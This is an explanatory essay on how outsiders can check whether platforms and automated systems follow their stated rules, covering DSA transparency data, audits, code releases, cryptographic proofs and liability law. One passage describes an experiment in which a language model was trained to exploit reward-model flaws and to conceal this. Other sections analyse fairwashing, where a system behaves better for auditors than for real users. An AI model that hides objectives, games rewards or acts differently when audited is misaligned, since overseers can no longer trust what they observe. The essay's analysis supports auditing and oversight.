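Incoherent pairs can be hard to find. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on a public dataset of 1,000 German bank customers to predict who was a bad credit risk. They treated employment, age, sex and personal status, and being a foreigner as the hidden facts. When they replaced all four hidden facts about a customer with another customer's, the prediction changed only 4.25% of the time. They estimated that someone would have to test 160 pairs to be 99% confident of finding an incoherent one, or 2,555 if the only hidden fact was sex and personal status. An operator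 can also block anyone who sends too many test cases.

The more a hidden fact affects decisions, the sooner a pair should turn up, so the method is best at catching the most serious abuses. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that users pool what they see, much as researchers ran 43 Uber accounts together to study surge pricing. A sellers' association with a few thousand members could pool their cases to look for pairs, which Ana can't do alone.

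### Statements of reasons and the public database

Europeans now receive very large numbers of explanations through the statements of reasons that Article 17 of the DSA requires. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), a statement must describe the restriction, the "facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision", any use of automation, and the ways to appeal. It must also identify the law or term the platform relied on and explain why the content is incompatible with it.

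Plaza could satisfy the last requirement by citing the resale rule and describing Ana's two sales, since these would justify the decision. But the phrase "relied on" seems to require more. If a manager ordered the search because of the video, then Plaza arguably relied on the video and ought to say so. However, the only person who would know about the omission also has a motive to leave the video out.

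Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, points out that nothing in Article 17 stops a platform from automating its statements of reasons, and expects larger platforms to do so. One program may then decide a case while another fills in a template, so the explanation could be unrelated to the decision even if nobody intended to deceive. Some users get no individual explanation. Husovec thinks a platform that changes its ranking to show less violent content overall must make a general disclosure to the public, but doesn't have to send a statement to each person whose posts lose viewers.

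The public database of these statements leaves out the moderated content, so nobody can use it to find two similar posts that a platform treated differently. It also leaves out the ways to appeal, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as relevant only to the recipient. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) doesn't count that omission as a defect in a database meant for transparency at scale. Researchers can apply for access to the underlying content under another article of the DSA, but *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) reports that this route hasn't proved reliable.

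The records may be vague partly because of the form that platforms fill in. Platforms must choose one of 17 categories, including "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Ranucci and colleagues note that the examples for this catch-all include nudity and prohibited goods, which largely overlap with more specific categories. Any breach of a platform's rules is also a breach of its terms, so two categories are often accurate, and platforms have no instruction about which to prefer. A platform that wants to reveal little can therefore choose the vaguer one without saying anything false.

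### When two official accounts of the same decisions differ

Large platforms also describe their moderation in periodic transparency reports, which have had to follow a common template since July 2025. In May 2026, Trujillo and colleagues compared eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 with their database entries. The table covers actions platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms. The counts in the reports and the database should be about the same.

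| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in its own report | Gap in the share of automated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million | Small |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million | Larger than Facebook's |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million | Very large |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million | Small |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million | Small |
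| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million | Very large |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million | Very large |
| X | None | 20.9 million | No comparison possible |

Pinterest had the largest gap in automation. In its report, it attributed a very high share of actions to software alone, but nearly all its database entries were for content found without automation and judged with only partial automation. For ads on YouTube, the two counts of actions were close, at about 49 million and 48 million, but the automated shares were far apart. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked no database entries as fully automated. Their gaps are smaller than this suggests because the comparison counted partial and full automation together.

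Another reason to doubt X's entries is that X marked almost all of them as manual decisions about synthetic media, such as deepfakes, and recorded making practically all of them on the day the content appeared.

Platforms' own records also conflict about what prompted a decision. Snapchat's database entries attribute about 1.76 million actions to users' notices of illegal content, but its report counts 2,961. A statement of reasons must include whether a notice led to the decision, so this discrepancy is about what caused the decisions.

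Many platforms file illegal content under breaches of their terms. LinkedIn and Pinterest say they do this whenever content violates both the law and their terms. Snapchat and TikTok say all their own-initiative actions rest on their terms, although TikTok filed more than 100 on grounds of illegality. Only Snapchat regularly used the field for marking such content as also illegal, in 28.9% of cases. Ranucci and colleagues cite the plausible motive that one set of terms is easier to apply than laws that vary between EU countries. The cited reason is then true and sufficient to justify the removal, but someone whose post was removed because a lawyer thought it was defamatory may never learn that the law played a part.

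Trujillo and colleagues stress that the discrepancies don't show what caused them. Separate teams may count or interpret "automated" differently, and outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate. The comparison also can't detect an action that a platform left out of both accounts. Even so, a company that can't give one consistent figure for how many decisions its software made is a poor source on why it made a particular one.

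### The 2024 European elections in the database

A large database might still reveal changes in what platforms remove, even if its individual entries are vague. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues tested this in *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), using 1.58 billion entries from the same eight platforms, covering March to October 2024. The European Parliament elections took place that June, and several platforms had told regulators they were taking special measures.

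The researchers tracked how many actions each platform took per day and how old the content was, and found no meaningful shift around the elections. They then examined eight unusual peaks and could connect only one to the vote. In September, LinkedIn removed a large number of comments that were about 45 days old and filed them under a specific category for harm to civic discourse or elections. On 10 May, TikTok suspended accounts in bulk, but its explanations were too general for the researchers to tell why.

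Tessa and colleagues warn against concluding that platforms did nothing. Some measures, such as promoting reliable information, don't restrict anyone's content and so produce no statement of reasons. The categories may also be too broad to show a change. Suppose Plaza normally removes 1,000 posts a day under a catch-all label, all of them spam. If it removes 700 spam posts and 300 false claims about polling places a day during an election, its database entries will look the same as before.

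Catch-all labels are common. In late 2024, platforms put an average of 41% of entries under "scope of platform service", which covers everything from nudity to age limits, down from 43% a year earlier. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and TikTok never filled in any of the optional fields. Some mandatory fields contained impossible values, including about 12,000 TikTok entries with a decision date earlier than the content's publication date. Such errors are a tiny fraction of the total, but they suggest that nobody checked the entries before sending them.

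### The right to an explanation

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a separate right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Such effects can include being refused credit, but presumably not having one holiday photo removed.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered the case of a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that showed very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

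An Austrian court asked an expert what information a woman scored by Dun & Bradstreet would need about her score. The expert listed her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let her check that this information was accurate, the expert also proposed giving her a list of other people's scores calculated under the same rule over 12 months. This is essentially the comparison in the bouncer problem, with Dun & Bradstreet supplying the other people's scores.

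The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a woman whose credit Dun & Bradstreet had assessed automatically was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied", so a justification constructed afterwards wouldn't meet that standard. The company also had to explain why the result used against her differed from the one it had sent her. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is an adequate explanation, because most people couldn't understand either one. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The Court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand which of her data were used and how.

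An explanation of what would have changed the decision is easier to test than a list of factors. If Dun & Bradstreet told an applicant that she would have passed with two more years at the same address, then a refusal two years later, with nothing else changed, would be evidence against that explanation.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, rather than decide for itself what to withhold. The authority or court then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the expert's list of scores. The person must still receive some information, and a country can't create a general exemption for trade secrets, as Austria had done.

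A judge or regulator may therefore be able to compare cases that the customer will never see. This partly solves the bouncer problem, but the company still supplies the material and might show an inspector something different from what it does to real people, which is called fairwashing.

### What reason-giving achieves when the reason may be a pretext

Ana's notice is useful even though she can't tell whether the reason it gives is the true explanation or a pretext. Plaza commits itself to a position when it cites a reason, and she can challenge that position without knowing anyone's motives. The notice could also do harm, though, if it persuades her not to complain.

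If she sold the tickets at face value, she can prove it with two receipts. A notice that mentioned only "a breach of our terms" would leave her guessing which of several hundred posts to defend. If Plaza sees the receipts and switches from the resale rule to another rule, that is evidence that the first reason was a pretext.

The DSA gives users several ways to argue that the stated reason for a decision wasn't the real one. They have at least six months to complain to the platform, which can't leave the decision on their complaint to software alone. They can then take the dispute to an independent body at little or no cost. Its decision doesn't bind the platform, but the platform has to pay the fees if it loses. Users can also go to court at any stage. Internal complaints often succeed, which shows that users can challenge stated reasons in practice, but not how many of those reasons were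 pretexts.

Having to cite a rule also limits whom Plaza can punish, because it must point to a breach. This protects fewer users as the number of rules grows. Suppose each user has a 2% chance of having broken any given rule, independently of the other rules. With five rules, about 10% of users have broken at least one, and Plaza has no plausible pretext for punishing the other 90%. With 50 rules, about 64% have broken at least one. A long rulebook that Plaza seldom enforces therefore gives it an excuse to act against most of its users.

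Ana's actual case is harder because she did break the rule. If her appeal is decided only on whether the cited reason justifies the suspension, she will lose. She needs someone to ask why Ben kept his account, and the law gives her some help. Platforms must handle complaints in a "non-discriminatory" and "non-arbitrary" way, which arguably entitles her to raise his case. Husovec also argues that when a platform rejects a notice of illegal content, it should explain its decision to the sender much as it would to a user whose post it had removed. On that view, if ticket touting is illegal where Ben lives and someone had reported him, Plaza would have had to give a reason for not acting against him, and Ana could compare it with the reason it gave her.

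## What audits and cryptographic proofs can show about rule adherence

Ana can compare her suspension with Ben's treatment only if Ben tells her about it. An auditor, who tests whether someone else's system behaves as claimed, can compare thousands of cases. But auditors usually depend on the platform for the cases, the answers or both, which limits what they can establish.

### What each kind of access allows

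Some auditors can only submit test cases and see the system's outputs. Others collect user-side data by copying public pages, running automated accounts or asking volunteers to share what they see. Some have internal records, such as logs, emails, guidelines and spending figures. An auditor with the code and the model weights (the numbers learned in training) can run the system privately.

The table shows what each kind of access allows under the three tests of constraint.

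| Access | Match test: do decisions fit the rule? | Change test: would another rule change them? | Conflict test: does the rule win when goals clash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Yes, on invented cases | The auditor can vary the case but usually not the rule | Only if the auditor guesses the other goal and builds cases around it |
| User-side data | Yes, on decisions users can see | Only by comparing decisions before and after a known rule change | Rarely, since users don't know what an advertiser spends |
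| Internal records | Yes, including decisions users never see | For past changes, along with whatever else changed that week | Yes, if the records cover revenue and exceptions |
| Code and weights | Only with real cases to run | Yes, by running the same cases under another rule | Only for goals built into the program |

A language model that reads its policy as part of each query is an exception to the first row, because the auditor can rewrite the policy.

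Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, point out that computer scientists regard testing from outside as the least powerful way to examine a program. In one experiment the paper mentions, changing a user's gender changed which job ads the user saw, but the experimenters could not show how. Even so, nearly all published audits test from outside. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, cite a review of 176 algorithm audits which found that only one, a study of 59 news apps, had inspected source code.

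Auditors sometimes need internal records rather than more technical access. Test ads might have shown that Meta kept running scam ads from large agencies, but only internal records could show that staff spared the agencies because of the revenue they brought in. Meta's code might not have shown this either, because people made the decision.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a 2025 experiment at Anthropic on how much access matters in an audit. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of a human judge. The researchers gave a language model invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model ended up doing whatever it believed a reward model would score highly,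 including exploiting flaws it had seen only in the documents. The researchers also trained it not to admit this.

Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only send it queries, and failed. One failure is weak evidence, and because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the result can't show which mattered more. But having only queries was a handicap, because a recipe with chocolate in it breaks no rule, and an auditor checking answers one at a time would have found little to object to.

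### Why one interface isn't enough

A platform that supplies all of an auditor's evidence can fairwash, or behave better for the auditor than for real users. Suppose a platform called Plaza promises to enforce its fraud rule equally against large and small advertisers. A regulator will accept the promise if Plaza's rejection rate for large advertisers' fraudulent ads is at least 80% of its rate for small advertisers'. The regulator submits 100 fraudulent ads from each group through an interface that Plaza built for audits.

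Plaza's live system would reject 90 of the small advertisers' ads and 30 of the large advertisers', a ratio of 33%. Plaza changes 42 of its answers and reports that it rejects 72 of the large advertisers' ads. The reported ratio is 80%, so Plaza passes, although nothing has changed on the live site.

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor with only this interface can't detect the deception. In plain steps, the proof runs as follows:

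1. The auditor sees only the answers that the platform chooses to send.
2. The platform knows the queries and the measure the auditor will apply, so it can work out its score before it answers.
3. If its real answers pass, the platform sends them.
4. If they fail, it looks for another set of answers to the same queries that passes.
5. If no such set exists, every platform would fail this test, including a perfectly fair one, so failing tells the auditor nothing.
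6. If such a set exists, the platform sends it.
7. A platform whose live system really behaved that way would have sent the same answers.
8. So the auditor can't tell the two platforms apart, and sending more queries through the same interface doesn't help.

This resembles the bouncer problem, except that it involves a whole set of answers rather than one explanation. It doesn't imply that most platforms that pass audits are cheating.

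The second step relies on the main assumption, that Plaza can tell the regulator's ads from ordinary ones. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) similarly assumes that the platform receives all the queries at once and can recognise them as an audit. The paper calls this the worst case for the auditor, since in practice auditors often send queries one at a time. If Plaza couldn't recognise the regulator's ads, it could pass the audit only by rejecting more of large advertisers' ads in general, which is what the regulator wants. But regulators often have to announce an audit, and a dedicated interface lets the platform identify exactly which queries to treat differently.

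*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) compares the danger that a system will behave differently when audited with the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which car software behaved differently during emissions tests. The evidence about platforms is less clear. Researchers found that TikTok's official data interface disagreed with its public site during the 2024 European elections, and that data Meta had supplied to academics was inconsistent. Such discrepancies can also come from bugs, so they don't show that anyone meant to deceive.

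### Checking one source against another

An auditor can check a platform's answers against evidence such as a private collection of posts that any fair moderation system should leave up. If the answers disagree with too much of the collection, the auditor has reason to suspect the platform of dishonesty. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this check fails if the platform knows the collection's contents, because it can then choose answers that match the evidence and pass the fairness test. A platform can therefore easily fool an auditor who relies on a well-known public dataset.

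*Leveraging Imperfect Sources* proposes comparing the audit interface with a second source that the platform can't tailor to the auditor, such as the site that ordinary users see. The two sources rarely match perfectly. For example, a hiring platform's audit interface might record each applicant's gender, while its ordinary application form asks only for a name. The auditor then has to guess gender from names, and a simple rule based on a name's last letters is right for 94.2% of the French names the researchers used.

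Some mismatches will therefore appear even if the platform is honest. Let *n* be the number of cases the auditor checks in both sources, *p* the accuracy of the matching and *g* the share of answers the platform has altered. A mismatch appears if the platform altered an answer and the matching was right, or if it left the answer alone and the matching was wrong, so

expected mismatches = *n* × [*g* × *p* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *p*)].

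With 127 checks and 94.2% accuracy, an honest platform produces about 7.4 mismatches on average. If the platform alters 10% of its answers, the average rises to 18.6. If the auditor accuses a platform only after 13 or more mismatches, then by this calculation the auditor would falsely accuse an honest platform about 3% of the time and catch the dishonest one about 94% of the time.

That second figure may be optimistic. In a simulation with income data, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report catching 70% of platforms that altered 32% of women's unfavourable results, fewer than the formula suggests. The exact rates are less dependable than the general pattern, which is that the further a platform is from compliance, the more answers it has to alter and the easier it is to catch. Plaza altered 42 of 200 answers (21%), a rate that would produce about 31 mismatches in 127 checks of the same accuracy.

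The auditor must also measure the accuracy of the matching independently. If Plaza supplied the figure and claimed 85% instead of 94.2%, the auditor would expect about 19 mismatches from an honest platform and would see nothing wrong with 18.6. The method also assumes that Plaza doesn't recognise the auditor on the ordinary site, which is why auditors disguise their connections and imitate normal users.

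Passing the comparison shows only that Plaza treats the auditor and its users alike. Plaza may still treat large advertisers more leniently in both places, and the regulator would need the original 80% test to detect that.

### What X's released code shows

An auditor who can read the code doesn't have to infer a system's behaviour from its answers. In March 2023, X, formerly Twitter, became the first very large platform to publish its ranking code in detail. Its owner, Elon Musk, said that anyone would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer examined a major update that X published in September 2025.

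The release has about 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished timeline that a user sees and traced each part back to what produced it. They recorded 13 places where they stopped because the running code depended on something X hadn't released.

The most important omission from X's code release concerns how posts are ranked. X's system predicts how likely a viewer is to like a post, reply to it and so on, then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. The release contains 30 weights, all set to zero, because X supplies the real values while the system is running. With the published values, every post would score zero. The models that make the predictions are missing too.

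Other parts of the code are readable, but the values in use are uncertain. The code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by another 0.75 if the post is a reply, so a reply from an author the viewer doesn't follow keeps about 56% of its original score. The live system can replace both numbers.

Grok, X's language model, can label posts as spam, violent or low quality, and filters can then remove some of those posts. The release doesn't define the labels or include the instructions Grok receives. A label's name is weak evidence of what it covers. For example, Bekavac and Mayer report that the "safety blocklist" of Meta's AI agent Muse includes the websites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

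Grok also labels posts as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses these labels only for metrics, and they don't affect recommendations. No filter or ranking step in the released code uses the labels, which is consistent with the comment. But the code can log how many posts of each kind a particular user has seen, and outsiders can't tell which other systems read those logs.

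Paid accounts on X show how an objective can become harder to see. In 2023, X's public code multiplied the scores of accounts that paid for a blue checkmark by four for viewers who followed them and by two for other viewers. Bekavac and Mayer found that X had deleted or disconnected these multipliers by 2025, but the checkmark is still an input to X's unreleased ranking model. It may raise a paying account's scores, lower them or have no effect.

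Released code can also lead people to accuse a platform of things it no longer does. X had left old code in place, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings in code that the 2025 system never runs. They noticed only because they checked whether each piece was connected to the timeline.

X later published a rewritten system in January 2026 and ranking weights in August, which reduced the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). This partly fills the gap left by the 30 zeros, because researchers can now calculate how the change should affect rankings and compare the result with what users see. If posts that attract many replies didn't fall in the rankings after the change, there would be reason to doubt that X was using the published weights.

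Without such a comparison, outsiders have only X's word that the published code is the code it runs. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, yet the repository that Bekavac and Mayer audited had received only two substantive updates since its first release. They conclude that the code shows investigators where to look. An investigator with legal powers can ask for the current value of a named setting, a request that is much harder to answer vaguely than one to explain the algorithm.

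### Procedural regularity and commitments

Kroll and colleagues propose addressing this uncertainty by designing systems that produce evidence about their own decisions. They doubt that publishing code would resolve it. Publication can expose private data or help tax cheats avoid an audit, and the code may be out of date before anyone has analysed it. If a system learns from data, its code shows how it learned but not the rule it arrived at.

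Their goal is procedural regularity, which means that the decision-maker applied one procedure, fixed in advance, to everyone. They break this down into four guarantees:

1. The decision-maker used the same policy for every decision.
2. It settled the whole policy, and recorded it reliably, before it knew whose cases it would decide.
3. Anyone who has the policy and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
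4. No interested party controls any random choices.

The second guarantee prevents a decision-maker from choosing a victim and then writing a rule to fit. A corrupt tax office that wanted to audit a critic could guess what the critic's tax return would contain and adopt a rule that selects returns like it. The rule needn't name the critic, since a postcode, gender and month of birth can be enough to identify one person.

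A decision-maker can fix a secret policy in advance with a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) lists the two properties a commitment needs: hiding, which means it reveals nothing about its contents, and binding, which means nobody can open it later to show different contents.

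Suppose Plaza wants to commit to its fraud policy on 1 March. It combines the policy file with a long random key and puts both through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file or find another file that gives the same string. Plaza publishes the string in a newspaper and keeps the policy and key. In June a court orders Plaza to hand them over and repeats the calculation. If the strings match, Plaza has handed over the policy it had in March.

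Plaza could cheat by sealing gibberish in March, or by claiming in June to have lost the key. The court would know that Plaza had misbehaved but not what it was hiding, and might reasonably assume the worst. A more serious gap is that the commitment proves only that the policy existed in March, not that Plaza ever used it.

### Tying a decision to a secret policy

Zero-knowledge proofs fill that gap by convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A simple game shows how this can work. Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and her colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and Ana says whether they have changed places. If the balls were the same, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After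 20 correct answers, her friend can be nearly certain that the balls differ, without knowing which one is red.

For a computer program, software first rewrites the whole calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications. Scaramuzza and colleagues express what the operator then proves as

*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*,

where *C* is the calculation, *x* is the public input, *y* is the public result and *w* stands for the secret values. The proof shows that the operator knows values of *w* that make the equation true. In modern systems, a verifier can check this quickly without repeating the calculation or learning *w*.

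Kroll and colleagues propose that an organisation publish three commitments for each decision. Commitment A seals the policy, B seals the facts of the case, and C seals the decision. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the policy in A, applied to the facts in B, gives the decision in C.

Suppose Plaza's secret threshold is 0.95 and Harbour Yield's ad scores 0.88. Plaza can prove that its committed policy sends this ad to the review queue, without disclosing the threshold or the score. Other advertisers receive proofs that refer to the same commitment A, so they can confirm that Plaza used one policy for all of them. If Plaza updates its software, it has to publish a new commitment, so everyone can see when the policy changed, though not how. A company that updates its software every two days could meet this requirement, but each commitment would fix its policy for only two days.

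### The visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues apply their proposal to the US diversity visa lottery, which offers up to 50,000 people a year the chance to settle in the United States. The State Department groups applicants by country of birth and randomly orders the applicants within each group. A formula sets how many people to take from the top of each list. Officials then check whether the winners qualify.

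In the lottery's 2012 round, programming errors and lax management led the department to announce incorrect results. Some people believe the government picks winners it favours, and winners may face reprisals at home from people who think they helped American agencies.

Publishing the lottery program's code wouldn't prove that the winners were chosen according to the rules. The program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so running it again would produce different winners. Publishing the list of applicants would violate their privacy. And an official could run an honest program many times in secret and announce whichever result included a friend.

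Kroll and colleagues would have the program calculate all its random choices from a single starting number, called a seed, so that the same seed always gives the same order. The State Department would commit to its software and to the applications. The seed would combine a secret number the department had committed to earlier with numbers drawn at a public ceremony, and possibly numbers supplied by applicants. No one could steer the result as long as at least one contributor chose at random and nobody could change their number after seeing the others. A zero-knowledge proof would then show that the committed software had produced the announced winners from the committed applications and the seed.

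This design would address most of the suspicions, but it wouldn't stop an official from adding fake applicants and giving their places to friends. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest borrowing methods from secure electronic voting.

The protocol's informal analysis also missed a flaw. Later researchers found that anyone whose case an authority had decided could falsely accuse that authority of cheating. Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018) explain in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* that if a taxpayer can claim to have submitted different figures from the ones the tax office used, and nobody can tell who is lying, the evidence protects neither side.

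They offer two repairs. In one, the taxpayer makes and signs a separate commitment to the figures before the office calculates anything, so neither side can later claim the figures were different. Software checked the logic of both repairs, taking about two hours for one and half an hour for the other. But their model left out the random part of the original protocol, so the result doesn't cover lotteries. It also assumes that whoever judges a dispute can find out whether the disputed result was correct.

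### What proofs cost for machine-learning models

Proof time matters more for Plaza, which makes thousands of decisions a day, than for a visa lottery that runs once a year. Scaramuzza and colleagues measured how long proofs take on a single desktop computer. Their smallest model, a logistic regression with 110 learned numbers, took about five millionths of a second to produce an answer and 0.6 seconds to prove it, roughly 100,000 times as long. Checking the proof took about 0.15 seconds. Proofs for versions of MobileNet, an image-recognition model with up to 3.5 million learned numbers, took about 7.8 seconds.

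At 0.6 seconds per decision, Plaza could prove all its decisions on 10,000 ads in 100 minutes, so computing time is not a serious obstacle for simple scoring models. Proofs for language models take much longer. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite a method that needs less computation but gives weaker guarantees, and it still took 22 seconds for a single token (a word or part of a word) from a language model with 7 billion learned numbers. At that rate, a decision with a 50-token explanation would take about 18 minutes.

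An operator can save computing time by proving only a sample of its decisions. For the smallest model, proving one in 100 took about 6 thousandths of a second per decision, averaged over all decisions. The auditor should choose the sample after the operator has committed to all its answers, since otherwise the operator could follow the rules only in the cases it had to prove. Even then, if Plaza altered 100 decisions, a 1% sample would have about a 63% chance of including at least one.

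Proofs usually cover a slightly rounded version of the model, because the proof's calculations need whole numbers. The rounding error can reach about one part in a thousand, which could put an ad that scores 0.9495 on the wrong side of a 0.95 threshold.

Scaramuzza and colleagues warn about a larger gap, between the model an operator has committed to and the model it runs. Plaza could prove that its approved model gives the right answers on the regulator's test ads while using a different model for real advertisers. This would also be fairwashing, because the proof would be valid but misleading. Plaza can close the gap by tying every real decision to the approved model. It could also use special hardware that reports which program is running, but then everyone has to trust the hardware's maker. Balan and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet built a system that could prove every stage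 of an AI model's life, from its training data to its answers.

### A proof covers the program, not the published rule

Suppose Plaza commits to its program and gives every advertiser a valid proof. The program still lets partner agencies' ads run while they wait for review, so Harbour Yield's ad runs for three days. The proof for that decision is valid because Plaza followed its program exactly. Plaza's managers introduced the exception for partner agencies to protect revenue, but it is part of the committed policy, and the proof does not reveal it.

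Kroll and colleagues accept that verification can't show whether a specification is lawful or wise. A committed policy can satisfy all four guarantees and still break the rule it is supposed to implement. If the Australian government had committed to Robodebt's income averaging in advance and proved every calculation, it would have had strong evidence that it applied the same rule to everyone, but the rule would still have been unlawful.

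Proofs can show more if somebody specifies a property to prove. Kroll and colleagues suggest proving that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were different. Plaza could likewise prove that its decision on an ad wouldn't change if the buyer spent ten times as much. But that proof wouldn't reveal the partner agency exception, which depends on the agency's name. An auditor would have to think to request a second proof in which the name changes too.

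A proof also can't cover decisions people make outside the program. If a manager disliked Ana's video and told staff to run her account through the system, the program would correctly report that she had resold two tickets, and the proof would confirm that result. But none of the three commitments would record the manager's choice to examine her account.

Someone also has to translate the published rule into a property that a computer can check. That is fairly easy for "we apply the same threshold to every advertiser". For "do not glorify violence", Plaza would first have to judge whether the fruit-stall post breaks the rule, and no proof can replace that judgment.

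## When the law makes a platform's stated rules binding

A court or regulator can penalise Plaza for breaking a published rule without finding out why Plaza broke it. Suppose Jo sees Harbour Yield's ad and loses $8,000. Because Plaza had published the sentence "we reject fraudulent ads", Jo could sue it for breaking a promise in its contract with her, and a consumer protection agency could accuse it of deceiving the public. In the EU, a regulator could also argue that Plaza has a legal duty to apply its own rules properly, whatever it promised Jo.

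### Contract law and *Calise v. Meta*

Terms of service are a contract, but platforms draft them and rarely promise much in them. In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a writer whom Twitter had banned under its hateful conduct policy sued for breach of contract. A California appeals court ruled for Twitter, partly because its terms allowed it to suspend accounts for any reason or none.

The court also relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996. It prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posted, and judges have used it to dismiss most lawsuits over content that platforms removed or left up. It seems to defeat Jo's case, because the lie in the ad came from Harbour Yield.

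In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), two Facebook users said that sellers had cheated them through ads on the site. They pointed out that Meta's own terms promised action against harmful conduct, and alleged that Meta had instead courted the scammers' business. The trial court dismissed the case under Section 230. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, revived part of it. Its reasoning went roughly like this:

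1. Section 230 protects a platform if the duty it allegedly broke comes from its role as a publisher of other people's content.
2. A negligence claim depends on a duty of that kind, since it would require Meta to take reasonable care over which ads it publishes.
3. A contract claim depends on a duty that Meta chose to accept by making a promise.
4. So if Meta promised to "take appropriate action" against scam ads, Section 230 doesn't release it from that promise.

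The negligence claim therefore failed, but the contract claims survived. The Ninth Circuit left the trial court to consider whether Meta had made such a promise and broken it.

After *Calise*, a sentence in the terms can determine whether a platform is liable for an ad. If Plaza had never published "we reject fraudulent ads", Jo would have no contract claim, even if it had treated Harbour Yield the same way.

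Plaza's lawyers may respond by deleting the sentence. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), an earlier case about a broken promise to take down fake profiles, the Ninth Circuit said that a general policy of monitoring content doesn't create a contract, and that a company can avoid liability by stating that it doesn't intend to be bound. "Appropriate action" is also vague, and a court might decide that a three-day wait for review was appropriate. Even if Jo wins, she may recover very little, because many platforms limit damages in their terms. If Plaza's limit is $100, it has little reason to worry about a lawsuit from her.

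European courts give companies less freedom over standard terms. Under EU consumer law, a term doesn't bind the consumer if the company imposes it in bad faith and it heavily favours the company. In 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that Facebook could ban lawful hate speech, but struck down its terms for removing posts and blocking accounts because Facebook had not committed to telling users about these decisions and giving them a chance to respond.

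The legal scholars Quintais, Appelman and Ó Fathaigh explain in *Using Terms and Conditions to apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation* why contract law gives users weak protection. It assumes that the parties are equals who could have negotiated other terms or gone elsewhere, but users of the largest platforms mostly have to accept the platforms' rules.

### Deception law and published promises

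A platform can violate deception law by breaking a published rule, even if the rule isn't part of a contract. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. If Plaza says "we reject fraudulent ads" and knowingly runs 40 of the 50 most profitable frauds, the FTC would have a good case.

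A deception claim would be weaker against a vague statement such as "we care deeply about your safety" than against a specific promise. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), the Ninth Circuit rejected a false advertising claim over YouTube's statements about its commitment to free speech because it considered them opinions that nobody could prove false. Deception law therefore applies mainly to specific statements, which gives a cautious company a reason to avoid making them.

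Under Section 5, the FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive statement, so it obtains an order and seeks a fine if the company breaks it. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly making it public. Facebook agreed to an order that year, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

The FTC is examining AI companies under the same law. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The inquiry shows that companies' published safety commitments may have legal consequences, though it isn't a finding that anyone broke the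 law.

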